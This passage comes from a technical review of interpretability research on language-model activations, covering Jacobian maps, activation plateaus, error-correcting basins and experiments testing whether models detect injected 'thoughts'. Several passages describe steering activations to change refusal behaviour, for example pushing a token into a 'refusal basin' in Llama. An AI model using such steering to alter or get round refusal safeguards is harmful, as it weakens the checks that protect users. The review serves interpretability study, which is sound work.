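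The texts mostly separated in jumps, so the smooth exponential growth expected in a chaotic system fitted them poorly. The Jacobian can't predict these jumps, because the chosen token stays the same until another token ranks higher. "Chaos" is therefore better read here as an analogy than as an established property of the model.

### Combining responses into a map of the network

A Jacobian has too many entries to inspect one by one. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, condenses it with two tools from control theory. Let B contain the sensitivity of every hidden unit to the input, and C the sensitivity of the output to every hidden unit. The diagonal entries of the controllability Gramian, BBᵀ, are each unit's squared sensitivity to the input. The diagonal entries of the observability Gramian, CᵀC, are each unit's squared effect on the output. A unit with a large controllability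 entry is easy to disturb from the input, and a unit with a large observability entry is a good place to inject if we want to see an effect at the output.

Moon then multiplies the two Gramians and takes the square roots of the eigenvalues of the result, known as Hankel singular values. They are supposed to rank the internal directions that carry most of the signal. The smaller of Moon's two examples has one input, two layers of two units and one output. At an input of 0.5,

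B = (0.740, −0.238, 0.464, 0.073) and C = (0, 0, 0.689, −0.438).

The only nonzero Hankel value is 0.288, which equals CB = 0.689 × 0.464 − 0.438 × 0.073, the ordinary derivative of the output with respect to the input. In general, Moon's Hankel values are the singular values of the whole network's Jacobian, so they contain no extra information about what happens inside the network.

The zeros in C are also a problem. Moon counts only a unit's direct effect on the output, so every unit in the first layer has an observability of zero. One of them still has the highest importance score in the network, 0.191 against 0.075 for the next unit, because with a single input the score is proportional to controllability alone. We could fix this by defining C with each unit's total effect through all later layers, which the Jacobian product gives.

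Moon's other example, a network with six hidden units, shows how local these maps are. Moving the input to a region where the units respond weakly reduced the largest Hankel value from 0.198 to 0.060. Moon presents the method as a starting point for others, and results from two toy networks don't show how it would work on a transformer.

#### Mechanistic tomography

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, starts from measured responses and works back to the effects of individual components. Suppose we change components 2 and 5 by amounts a₂ and a₅. If their effects x₂ and x₅ simply add, the output changes by a₂x₂ + a₅x₅. One measurement can't separate the two effects, but several measurements with different amounts can. Written for all components and measurements at once, this is

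y = Ax + w.

Each row of A is one intervention, y holds the measured responses divided by the size of the intervention, x is the unknown map, and w is everything the sum leaves out.

Increasing the size ε of the interventions increases one error in w and reduces another. The error from the network's curvature is proportional to ε, while any fixed measurement error is divided by ε. If these errors are 0.01ε and 0.04/ε, their sum is smallest at ε = 2, where each is 0.02. Erramilli derives the general formula for the best size but didn't use it to choose the sizes in the experiments.

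The experimenter starts with the map that needs the least computation among those that might work. With access to the network's gradients, this map is the derivative, which one backward pass gives for all components. The experimenter then tests it on held-out interventions. If the predictions are all too large or too small by the same factor, one correction factor is enough. If the errors depend on which components change together, the map needs terms for pairs of components.

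Erramilli first tried this on a small transformer trained on sequences with a known hidden structure. Each of the 32 components was a combination of layer and token position. Because four of them accounted for 98.4% of the map's squared length, twelve combined interventions were enough to recover a map that explained 93.5% of the variance in new responses. Disturbing the components one at a time would have taken 32 interventions. Choosing how many components to keep required a separate validation set, and the method would not save measurements on a map with many effects of similar size.

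In the same transformer, the derivative explained 94% of the variance in responses to interventions of size 5 and 82% at size 8. It overestimated the larger responses, and a single correction factor raised the 82% to 96%. Eight test interventions were nearly enough to find that factor. This suggests the derivative may be useful a little outside its strict range, but all of these figures come from one small trained model.

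A correction factor can't help when an effect appears only if two components change together. If the output is the product of two components and both are at zero, the derivative with respect to each is zero, but changing both by 1 changes the output by 1. Erramilli planted effects of this kind in an artificial system with 64 components, which has 2,016 possible pairs. Maps without pair terms explained less than half of the variance. With pair terms included, 64 to 72 combined interventions were enough to recover the planted effects. With access to second derivatives, 12 to 24 queries were enough, partly because the artificial system was exactly quadratic.

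Erramilli found real pair effects in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as one where Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a book to someone, so the next word should be "Bob". Earlier researchers had identified three main attention heads that promote the correct name and eight backup heads. Disabling the main heads reduced the score for "Bob" relative to "Alice" by 0.463, and disabling the backups reduced it by 0.350. Disabling both reduced it by 1.869, more than twice the sum, because the backups matter much more when the main heads are disabled.

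For predicting new combinations, however, the most important pair was the main heads and two further heads that suppress names the main heads have already promoted. Disabling the suppressing heads therefore has a large effect only while the main heads still work. Adding a term for the main and suppressing heads cut the average prediction error from 0.386 to 0.259, while the term for the main and backup heads cut it only to 0.377. This ranking applies to whole groups of heads, and the prediction test used a single sentence template.

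Erramilli injected combinations of eight vectors into Qwen2.5-7B, one at each of eight layers, and measured the model's tendency to begin its reply with a refusal. A map without pair terms explained 98.3% of the variance, and adding all 28 raised this only to 98.4%. The test used an injection size halfway between the two sizes used for fitting, so it provides little evidence about sizes outside that range.

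Whether pairs seem necessary also depends on the components we choose. Erramilli built small transformers that detect an A followed by a B, using a compiler that turns programs into network weights. When the list of components included the finished detector, a sum explained everything. When it included only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", a sum explained about half of the variance, and adding their product explained the rest. The network was the same in both cases, so a pair effect does not necessarily mean that the network itself combines two things in a complicated way. None of these maps tracks what happens between the intervention and the output.

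### Using the derivative to read an activation

The Jacobian predicts changes in the output, so multiplying it by an entire activation need not reproduce the output itself. For the layer that squares its input, the slope at 3 is 6, and 6 × 3 is 18, whereas the layer's output is 9. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, avoids this mismatch by freezing the network's nonlinear parts at the values they take on a given text. For the squaring layer, this means treating 3² as 3 × 3 and holding one of the threes fixed. The slope is then 3, and 3 × 3 gives the correct output of 9.

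However, the frozen version is unsuitable for predicting the effect of a disturbance. If the input rises by 0.01, the output rises by 0.06, but the frozen slope predicts a rise of 0.03. As Fernando and Guitchounts point out, Golden's matrices can't measure sensitivity. The matrices do show a similar concentration into very few directions in Llama 3.2 3B, so a different calculation gives the bottleneck some support.

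*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, uses a Jacobian to read activations. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is a modified logit lens. Before applying the model's final map to a middle activation, the J-lens multiplies the activation by a matrix J that estimates how changes at that layer affect the last layer. This step is meant to correct for the possibility that layers represent the same thing in different directions. If J is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

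Gurnee and colleagues claim that the lens finds what a model is ready to put into words, including intermediate reasoning steps that it doesn't write down. They compare these contents to those of a global workspace, part of a theory of how some brain activity becomes available for report and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison with the difference between a deliberate plan and the automatic control of posture. Hugging Face's *J-Space* cautions that the findings don't establish whether Claude has subjective experiences.

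The J-lens only partly belongs with the methods above, because it injects nothing. It applies a derivative to a whole activation, as in the squaring example, so the small-disturbance rule doesn't guarantee that its readings are right, and its value has to be established by tests.

In one independent test on GPT-2, a self-described beginner measured how highly the J-lens and the logit lens each ranked the token that the model would finally choose, on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and practically tied at the other. It also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, where it should have had an advantage. Estimating J from 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help, though Gurnee and colleagues used about 1,000. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so this is only weak evidence about larger models.

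The same test showed that a lens can get a misleadingly good result by favoring common tokens such as commas, which can rank the right token highly. Both lenses' scores include the same constant, which had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting it changed the ranks enormously, but the J-lens still did worse than the other lens at every layer.

The other problem came from outlier coordinates. After the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the J-lens seemed to do better at 7 of 11 layers. But it had only nine different top guesses across all 60 prompts, all filler. The remaining entries belonged to two of the coordinates in which GPT-2 has massive activations. Anyone testing such a lens should therefore read its guesses before trusting the average rank.

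## Larger injections: resistance, recovery and privileged directions

The Jacobian predicts that doubling a small injection doubles its effect. Larger injections in trained language models often don't follow this rule. The output hardly changes as the injection grows, then changes abruptly. Researchers call the flat range an activation plateau.

### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2 small by turning activations toward random directions. They took the last token's activation near the start of the network, using ten-token snippets of web text, and turned it while keeping its length fixed. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its own length. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau. Heimersheim cautions that this may only show that GPT-2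 behaves strangely on activations it never produces.

A random direction leads nowhere in particular. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, instead moved in a straight line from one real activation to another. They ran two prompts, recorded the last token's activation after the first layer of each (A and B), and replaced A in the first run with

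A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the last layer's activation had moved from the baseline run, as a share of the distance it moved at α = 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". Along the path between the two prompts' activations, the output stayed almost the same near both ends and jumped in between. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two activations lie in different stable regions, each a set of activations with nearly the same output, and that the other two probably share one. The second conclusion is weaker, because dividing by the final distance hides how much the output changed. The output of untrained networks, which have no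 stable regions, also changes at a nearly constant rate.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper with training. A steeper typical curve could mean that boundaries separate more of the pairs, or that each boundary is narrower. Maps of the plane through three real activations support the second explanation, and a few also suggest that regions split during training.

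As one interpolation crossed a single visible boundary, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last feed-forward network changed sign. Each sign change roughly corresponds to entering a new linear piece of a ReLU network, so one stable region contains many pieces. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behavior in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations, so the exception may depend on the method or the model version.

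#### How a boundary forms

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, tracked the interpolation through GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. At each layer, they compared the disturbed activation x with the activations A and B of the two original runs:

|x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|).

The value is 0 at A and 1 at B. For pairs with a plateau, each layer flattened the ends of the curve and steepened its middle. A plateau can therefore arise without a special layer that detects and removes disturbances.

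Weak effects can compound across layers. Suppose, for example, that A is at position 0 and B is at position 1, and that every layer moves a point from t to 3t² − 2t³, a gentle S-shaped curve. A point that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and then 0.005. The first layer moves it only about 0.08, but after four layers it has almost reached A. A point that starts at 0.7 ends up equally close to B, and only points very near 0.5 remain in the middle.

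To find the source of the effect, Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced the outputs of every feed-forward network with their averages over the interpolation, and the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to attention made little difference. The feed-forward networks' Jacobians (their matrices of derivatives) were also small on the plateaus and peaked in size at the boundaries.

However, the experiment changed only the last token, so attention had little chance to affect the result. An injection into an earlier sentence can also change what later tokens attend to. The evidence against normalization as the cause of the plateaus is stronger. Normalization alone can make the response to a huge injection look flat, but a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without it had almost identical plateaus.

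### Correction or dilution

Hahami and colleagues interpret the fading of their injection in Llama as active attenuation. Dilution alone could explain why the cosine returned toward 1, but the projection could decay only if later layers wrote something opposed to the injected vector. They don't plot the total distance between the runs, so we can't tell from their data how much of the disturbance disappeared and how much moved into other directions.

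Some evidence suggests that disturbances move into other directions. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studies a model that can detect injected concepts, and reports that between layers 28 and 41 the displacements for 18 different concepts all turned steadily toward one shared direction associated with detection. In such a model, a falling projection on the original vector would partly reflect a change of direction, and the information that something was injected would survive.

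Hahami and colleagues also use recovery to explain why their model couldn't locate injections at late layers, but this explanation is weak because a late injection has fewer layers left in which to fade. They also suggest that too few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer, which is a better explanation. The size of the injection may matter too. Rubin and colleagues measured a typical activation length of 2.46 at layer 2 of the same model, so an injection of size 5 was about twice as long as the activation. Activations are longer at later layers, so the same injection is smaller relative to them. The experiment included sizes up to 20, though, so size alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

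#### Activations that shrink

Activations that get shorter are stronger evidence of correction. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) injected artificial activations into Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Some had the same mean and covariance as real activations. Real activations generally got longer from layer to layer, but these artificial ones got shorter at many layers.

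Dilution can't cause this. If a layer adds u to an activation h, the new squared length is

|h|² + 2h · u + |u|².

An update perpendicular to h always makes h longer. To shorten h, the layer has to add a vector that points partly against it, which is very unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the network moves the artificial activations toward more natural states. But length alone isn't enough to tell which state an activation moves toward, and these activations have no baseline run to return to.

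In another experiment, they sent a circle of activations through several layers and measured where the layers stretched it. If the circle passed through two real activations, the layers compressed it near each one and stretched it in between. Two artificial activations usually shared a single compressed region. The barrier formed by this stretching was higher between real activations than between artificial ones in 94% to nearly 100% of comparisons, depending on the model.

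A linear map couldn't pass this test, because it turns a circle into an ellipse and its stretching has only one minimum in each half-turn. Two minima less than half a turn apart therefore require a nonlinear response. A single dip around one real activation, which Finlayson and colleagues also report, is weaker evidence of nonlinearity, because a linear map produces one whenever it stretches the activation's direction more than the perpendicular one. In some experiments, they also removed all context except the marker that begins a text, to isolate the feed-forward networks.

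The compressed areas, which the paper calls basins, also matter for behavior. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins along the direction that separates the two. Moving one token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Another experiment steered output from English to Chinese. Choosing the steering strength for each activation so that it landed in the Chinese basin produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did.

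#### Correction without an injection

During ordinary processing, each layer also tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added to the stream. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine between consecutive layers' additions averaged about −0.2, a turning angle of 102°. If both additions have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. For two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, even a cosine of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero.

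The pattern was absent early in training and became stronger as training went on. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the inappropriate ones.

This mechanism could cancel part of an injected vector, but it can't be the general cause of plateaus, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2, the model in which researchers first measured plateaus. They found it in five of seven model families, and the other exception was Phi.

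Recovery isn't universal either. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports two patterns across five models. In some models, the disturbed and undisturbed runs diverged early and came back together by the middle layers. In others, they moved further apart toward the output. This second pattern was stronger in larger models across three Qwen2.5 models, and results from two Llama models were consistent with this. The study measures divergence by cosine, so some of the recovery could be dilution, where a disturbance of constant size has less effect on the cosine as the stream grows. Dilution can't explain the increasing divergence, because it would make divergence shrink.

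Correction can also be incomplete. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that later layers partly reversed rotations of the part of an activation that lies in a narrow subspace close to the model's prediction. In GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model from OpenAI, up to about 30° of rotation remained on varied prompts. The diffusion model in *Subliminal Clocks* recovered from all but extreme injections, and this correction may explain why steering at early layers had no effect.

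These results make it likely that trained networks actively correct some disturbances. How much of the recovery in Llama is correction remains open.

### A test for privileged directions

One theory predicts that error correction depends on direction. It starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120° apart. When only one is active, at strength 1, reading either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0. In thousands of dimensions, the overlaps are much smaller, but there are many more of them.

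If later layers compute with these features, false readings can accumulate. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a network must suppress this interference while letting genuine features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction. It implies that an injection along one feature should have more effect than one of the same length split between two, because each half looks more like interference.

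They tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B:

1. Take the last token's activation at layer 2 for each of 30 five-token snippets of web text. These are the anchors.
2. Choose two directions, d₁ and d₂, and make them perpendicular to each other and to the activation.
3. Turn the activation toward d₁ by increasing angles while keeping its length fixed. At each angle, measure the distance from the baseline run at the second-to-last layer and take the median over the anchors. Do the same for d₂.
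4. Set a threshold at half of the smaller of the two largest responses. The plateau-breaking angle is the first angle at which the response exceeds it.
5. Repeat this for mixtures, cos φ d₁ + sin φ d₂, with φ between 0° and 90°.
6. Fit a curve to the plateau-breaking angles.

If α is the plateau-breaking angle of a mixture, and α₁ and α₂ are those of the pure directions, the curve is

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

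This is a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse at p = 2 and bulges out toward a rectangle as p increases. A larger p means mixtures need larger rotations than the pure directions do. The formula divides by α₁ and α₂, so it doesn't matter whether one direction has a stronger effect than the other.

#### What they found

For the concepts of wealth and gender, p was 2.40. The results for all pairs were:

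| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result uses 318 pairs formed from 33 directions. Its interval is well above those of all three controls, including the strictest, the random-difference directions. The evidence from MELBO is weaker because its interval overlaps the controls'. MELBO's search for directions with large effects could also favor those whose mixtures have smaller effects.

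The contrastive result held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the threshold, the text, the token position, or the measure of the response. Across these settings, the mean p ranged from 2.24 to 2.63. As they rotated the contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

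The effect is consistent but small. Suppose both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle, α₁. For an even mixture, φ = 45°, so cos φ and sin φ both equal 1/√2, and the formula becomes

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁.

At p = 2.3, the factor is 1.046. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°, the mixture breaks it at about 31.5°. If the network reacted only to the feature with the larger share, p would be infinite and the factor would be 1.41. The fitted curves were typically off by less than 2%, so the effect is larger than the errors, but not by much.

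Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p may be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. They tested this with a toy network that removes noise from inputs whose features are known. In that network, p was 3–3.4 along the true feature directions. It fell to 2.3–2.6, close to the value in the language models, along directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

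The toy network shows that the method can detect error correction, but not that error correction causes the result in language models, because the toy suppresses small signals by design. Its units apply tanh³, which turns an input of 1 into 0.44 but an input of 0.1 into 0.001.

#### Why a linear response gives p = 2

Suppose the response is linear, as for a very small injection. Write the displacement as x along d₁ plus y along d₂. If a and b are the lengths of the responses to one unit of each, and c is the cosine between these responses, the squared length of the total response is

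a²x² + b²y² + 2abcxy.

When c = 0, all displacements with the same response lie on an ellipse whose axes are the pure directions, so p = 2. The same is true if the output depends nonlinearly on this length, for example staying flat up to a threshold. A plateau with a sharp edge can therefore have p = 2, so finding a plateau isn't evidence of privileged feature directions.

An elliptical response also has too few axes for superposition. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, it has at most 4,096 independent axes, so it can't privilege a much larger number of features. This is why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider p > 2 necessary for error correction in superposition.

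However, a tilted ellipse can look like p > 2 over a quarter-turn. The two directions are perpendicular at the injection layer, but their responses near the output needn't be. If the network is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture has to be larger than an injection along either one alone by a factor of 1/√(1 + c), where c is the overlap between the responses. This factor is 1.046 when c is about −0.09, so a slight negative overlap would look like p = 2.3.

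Mixing d₁ with −d₂ would separate the two explanations. A tilted ellipse predicts that this mixture breaks the plateau about 4% earlier than the pure directions. Feature-specific error correction predicts that the mixture breaks the plateau about 5% later than they do, if the network responds the same way to both signs. The published fits cover only mixtures with positive amounts of both directions.

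A tilt is nevertheless unlikely to explain the whole result. The sign of many contrastive directions is arbitrary, since an experimenter can subtract poverty from wealth or wealth from poverty. So some pairs should have a positive overlap and others a negative one, which would leave the median p near 2. The language directions all lead away from English, so their signs aren't arbitrary, and the extra measurements would still be worthwhile.

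#### Other explanations

Plateaus may have nothing to do with superposition. A reader of the original post by Heimersheim and Mendel pointed out that a model that behaves correctly should give similar outputs for many similar inputs. If it also represents information along directions, we would expect plateaus around real activations even without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that superposition isn't the only explanation, but thought some kind of error correction was still needed.

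This objection affects the value of p less than it affects the existence of plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim similarly argue that even if plateaus are just learned robustness, the network still treats contrastive directions differently from the controls.

The network may respond differently to these directions for some reason other than their being features, though. Real activations may lie on a curved surface, with later layers moving nearby activations back onto it. Or, if stable regions correspond to differences in meaning, a contrastive direction may lead to a neighboring region by a shorter route than a mixture does. Random-difference directions don't rule this out, because averaging 30 unrelated differences gives a direction that probably doesn't lead to any particular region.

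A high p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Can a model report an injection?

If the effects of an injection last until the model answers, the model might be able to report it. Lindsey tested this by telling Claude models that an experimenter might inject a "thought", then asking whether they detected one and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to say that it had noticed something, and to say so before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

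Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 random words, at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. This is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%. The pretrained models Lindsey tested, which had no further training as assistants, gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

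Explaining the experiment to the model affected the results. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 without this explanation whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the rate of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

#### A bias toward "yes"

An injection could make a model say "yes" without giving it any information about its internal state. Lindsey checked for this by asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no", and the injections didn't produce more "yes" answers.

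Hahami and colleagues ran the same control on Llama 3.1 8B and got the opposite result. An injection of size 5 at layer 0 raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases correlated at 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

Without the control, detection would have seemed 97.3% accurate in this setting. That figure also depends on counting an answer as correct if its score moved toward "YES" from Llama's starting point, which favored "NO" by 3.96. Even after an increase of 3.19, Llama would still usually have answered "NO".

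Asking which sentence contains the injection avoids this problem, because a general preference for "yes" doesn't favor any particular sentence. Hahami and colleagues also injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. Llama answered correctly up to 83% of the time after injections at layer 3, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore had some information about the injection that didn't show up in its yes-or-no answers.

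#### What a classifier could read

Rubin and colleagues compared the model's answers with a probing classifier that read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Both had to choose which of nine sentences contained the injection, so chance was 11.1%. With an injection of strength 4, OLMo 3 32B gave these results:

| Training stage and injection layer | Classifier | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
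| After 8.4 billion tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The information was available long before the model could report it. Before the model was trained, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when its training labels were shuffled. In separate random networks with no question in the prompt, a classifier could find an injection of strength 8 from a token 256 tokens after the list. It was right 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% without an injection.

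The architecture carries a trace of the injection to later tokens, and the model only has to learn to turn that trace into a sentence number. Given these results, a correct answer doesn't require a general ability to examine its own computation.

The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because each was trained on 288 labeled examples while the model was given none. Part of the gap could come from the model's unfamiliarity with the task. The classifier's success also doesn't prove that the model uses the same information when it answers correctly. In the random networks, classifiers trained on numbered lists fell to about chance on lists without numbers, so they had learned something fairly specific to the format.

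#### Noticing that something is wrong

The released OLMo model could also locate random vectors, which have no meaning. After injections at layer 6, its answers were right 42.8% of the time for concept vectors and 32.6% for random ones. This suggests that much of the ability is detecting something unusual rather than identifying a concept.

In Lindsey's task, random vectors were much less effective than concept vectors. Claude detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it detected 9 in 100. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4, but the words Claude named had no clear pattern. This may be because Claude has a mechanism that detects activations that are unusual for their context, but only along certain directions.

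The model may also simply assign a low probability to an altered sentence. It could then find the sentence as it finds one with odd wording, without introspection. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, examine this possibility by showing a model two copies of a sentence and disturbing the activations of only one. They compare the disturbed copy's probability with that of the undisturbed copy, and with the probability the same copy would have had without the disturbance. The second comparison is the better control because a repeated sentence is easier to predict than its first occurrence. They speculate that models track how far a sentence's activations are from those expected at each layer and token.

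## Comparing prompts that differ by one edit

Editing the text is another way to disturb a network. The experimenter changes only one element of a prompt and compares the paths of the same target word in the two versions. The main difficulty is that a one-word edit can also change the prompt's length and the positions of later words, either of which could change the path.

### The river bank test

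Di Sipio and colleagues based their test on an analogy with physics. During the 1919 solar eclipse, stars near the sun appeared displaced because the sun's mass curves spacetime and so bends their light, as general relativity predicts. In the analogy, an ambiguous word such as "bank" is the starlight, and a word that settles its meaning, such as "river", is the sun. "River" should therefore bend the path of "bank" through the layers.

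They wrote 50 triples of sentences, of which this is the published example:

- with: "They went to the river bank yesterday."
- without: "They went to the bank yesterday."
- base: "They went to the river bank."

The base sentence is the control. It also lacks one word of the original, but "yesterday" has little to do with which kind of bank is meant. If meaning bends the path, removing "river" should change the path of "bank" more than removing "yesterday" does. The averages for BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, were:

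| Difference between the two paths | Disambiguating word removed | Other word removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance at the last layer | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Average distance over all layers | 10.22 | 4.47 |
| Mismatch in the direction of the bends | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Average gap in turning angle | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Removing the disambiguating word had the larger effect on all four measures, as it did in the other seven base-size and large models compared. However, the gap in turning angle is tiny, about 3° if the 0.05 is in radians. Context changes where the word goes and which way it turns much more than how sharply it turns.

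Di Sipio and colleagues also compared the sentence without "river" to the base sentence and found a slightly larger difference still, with an average distance of 11.31. This adds little evidence, because those two sentences differ by both edits. Di Sipio and colleagues conclude that removing the disambiguating word alters the path more than adding it does. But all four measures give the same value whichever sentence comes first, so the measures can't distinguish adding from removing.

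#### The word moves

The published example has a confound. Removing "river" moves "bank" from the sixth word of the sentence to the fifth, while removing "yesterday", the control edit, leaves it sixth. BERT adds a learned position vector to each word's embedding, so removing "river" changes the activation of "bank" before the first layer, whereas in the control the two paths start from the same point.

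Position probably doesn't explain the whole result. DeBERTa-large uses the relative positions of words instead of adding position vectors to its input, yet its average distance was 23.83 for the disambiguating word and 8.40 for the other word. However, removing "river" also brings "bank" one word closer to "They went to the", so even this model's result doesn't isolate the effect of meaning.

The two deleted words also have different grammatical roles. "River" is part of the same noun phrase as "bank", while "yesterday" specifies when the people went. Removing a modifier that doesn't change the meaning of "bank", such as "old" in "the old bank", might change the path of "bank" just as much.

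Replacing "river" with another modifier would solve both problems. "They went to the savings bank yesterday" changes the kind of bank, while using "canal" instead of "savings" would keep it the same. "Bank" has a modifier in all three versions, and it stays in the same position if "river", "savings" and "canal" are each one token. A larger effect for "savings" than for "canal" would be much better evidence that the meaning matters, especially if it held over many such pairs.

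Unlike the published control, the replacement design would also work in models that read from left to right. In GPT-2, "yesterday" comes after "bank" and so can't affect it. Removing "yesterday" would therefore give a difference of exactly zero, and any edit before "bank" would give a larger one.

#### Replacements have to come early enough

Manson used 20 sets of prompts, each with a neutral version and four versions that replaced some of its wording to express a moderate or strong, positive or negative "concern". For example, in "Before presenting your findings, practice your delivery repeatedly", the last word was replaced with "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately". Manson ran the prompts through Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b and measured how sharply each token's path curved and how far it moved per layer, using lengths based on the effect on the logits. In LLaMA, both measures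 rose with the strength of the concern. In Gemma, the measures also changed, but they differed little between moderate and strong concern.

In this example, the changed word is the last word, so only the full stop comes after it. At the changed word, the comparison is between the paths of "repeatedly" and "desperately", which have different embeddings and so could take different paths without any influence from context. The strong words might also be rarer or split into more tokens than the moderate ones.

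Manson counts it as a finding that the curvature hardly changed before the edited word. The architecture guarantees this because both models process text from left to right, so the result is best used as a check on the code. "Practice nervously before presenting your findings" would be a more useful prompt, because the experimenter could track "findings", which is the same word in the same place in every version.

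### What random steps would look like

Any path through thousands of dimensions looks bent by everyday standards, so Di Sipio and colleagues compared their paths with a null model. They recorded the path of one noun or verb from each of 100 English sentences. For each path, they generated 1,000 artificial ones with the same step lengths but random directions.

We can calculate what angles to expect in the artificial paths. In BERT's 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√768 = 0.036, so the angle is usually within about 2° of 90°. An angle below 80° or above 100° is nearly five standard deviations away, and the artificial BERT paths had practically none. MiniLM has only 384 dimensions, so a set of 1,100 angles should have about 0.35 below 80° on average, and the null model gave 0.34.

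Nearly perpendicular steps also fix the length-to-chord ratio at about √N for N equal steps, or 3.46 for BERT-base's 12 layers. The null model gave 3.42, slightly less because the steps aren't equally long. Dimension and depth alone can therefore explain a ratio of 3.4 in a 12-layer model. To compare models of different depths, we need to divide each ratio by its null value. BERT-large, with 24 layers, had a ratio of 10.07 and BERT-base had 5.29, but relative to their null models the ratios were 2.1 and 1.5.

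BERT-base's 5.29 is well above 3.42, but a path can reach it without bending sharply anywhere. If the 12 steps were equally long, an average angle of 93° between all pairs of steps would be enough, because the slight cancellations across the 66 pairs add up. The turning angles fit this. Of 1,100 angles, 25 were below 80° and 20 were above 100°, so about 96% were in the band that Di Sipio and colleagues treat as close to random.

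Other models departed from the null model in different ways. In DeBERTa-base, 236 of 1,100 angles were above 100° and 21 were below 80°, so its layers often partly reversed the previous step. RoBERTa-large showed the opposite pattern, with 563 of 2,300 angles below 80° and 23 above 100°. The small DeBERTa model had a slightly lower ratio than its null model (p = 1.00), although the caption of the table with this result gives every p-value as below 0.005.

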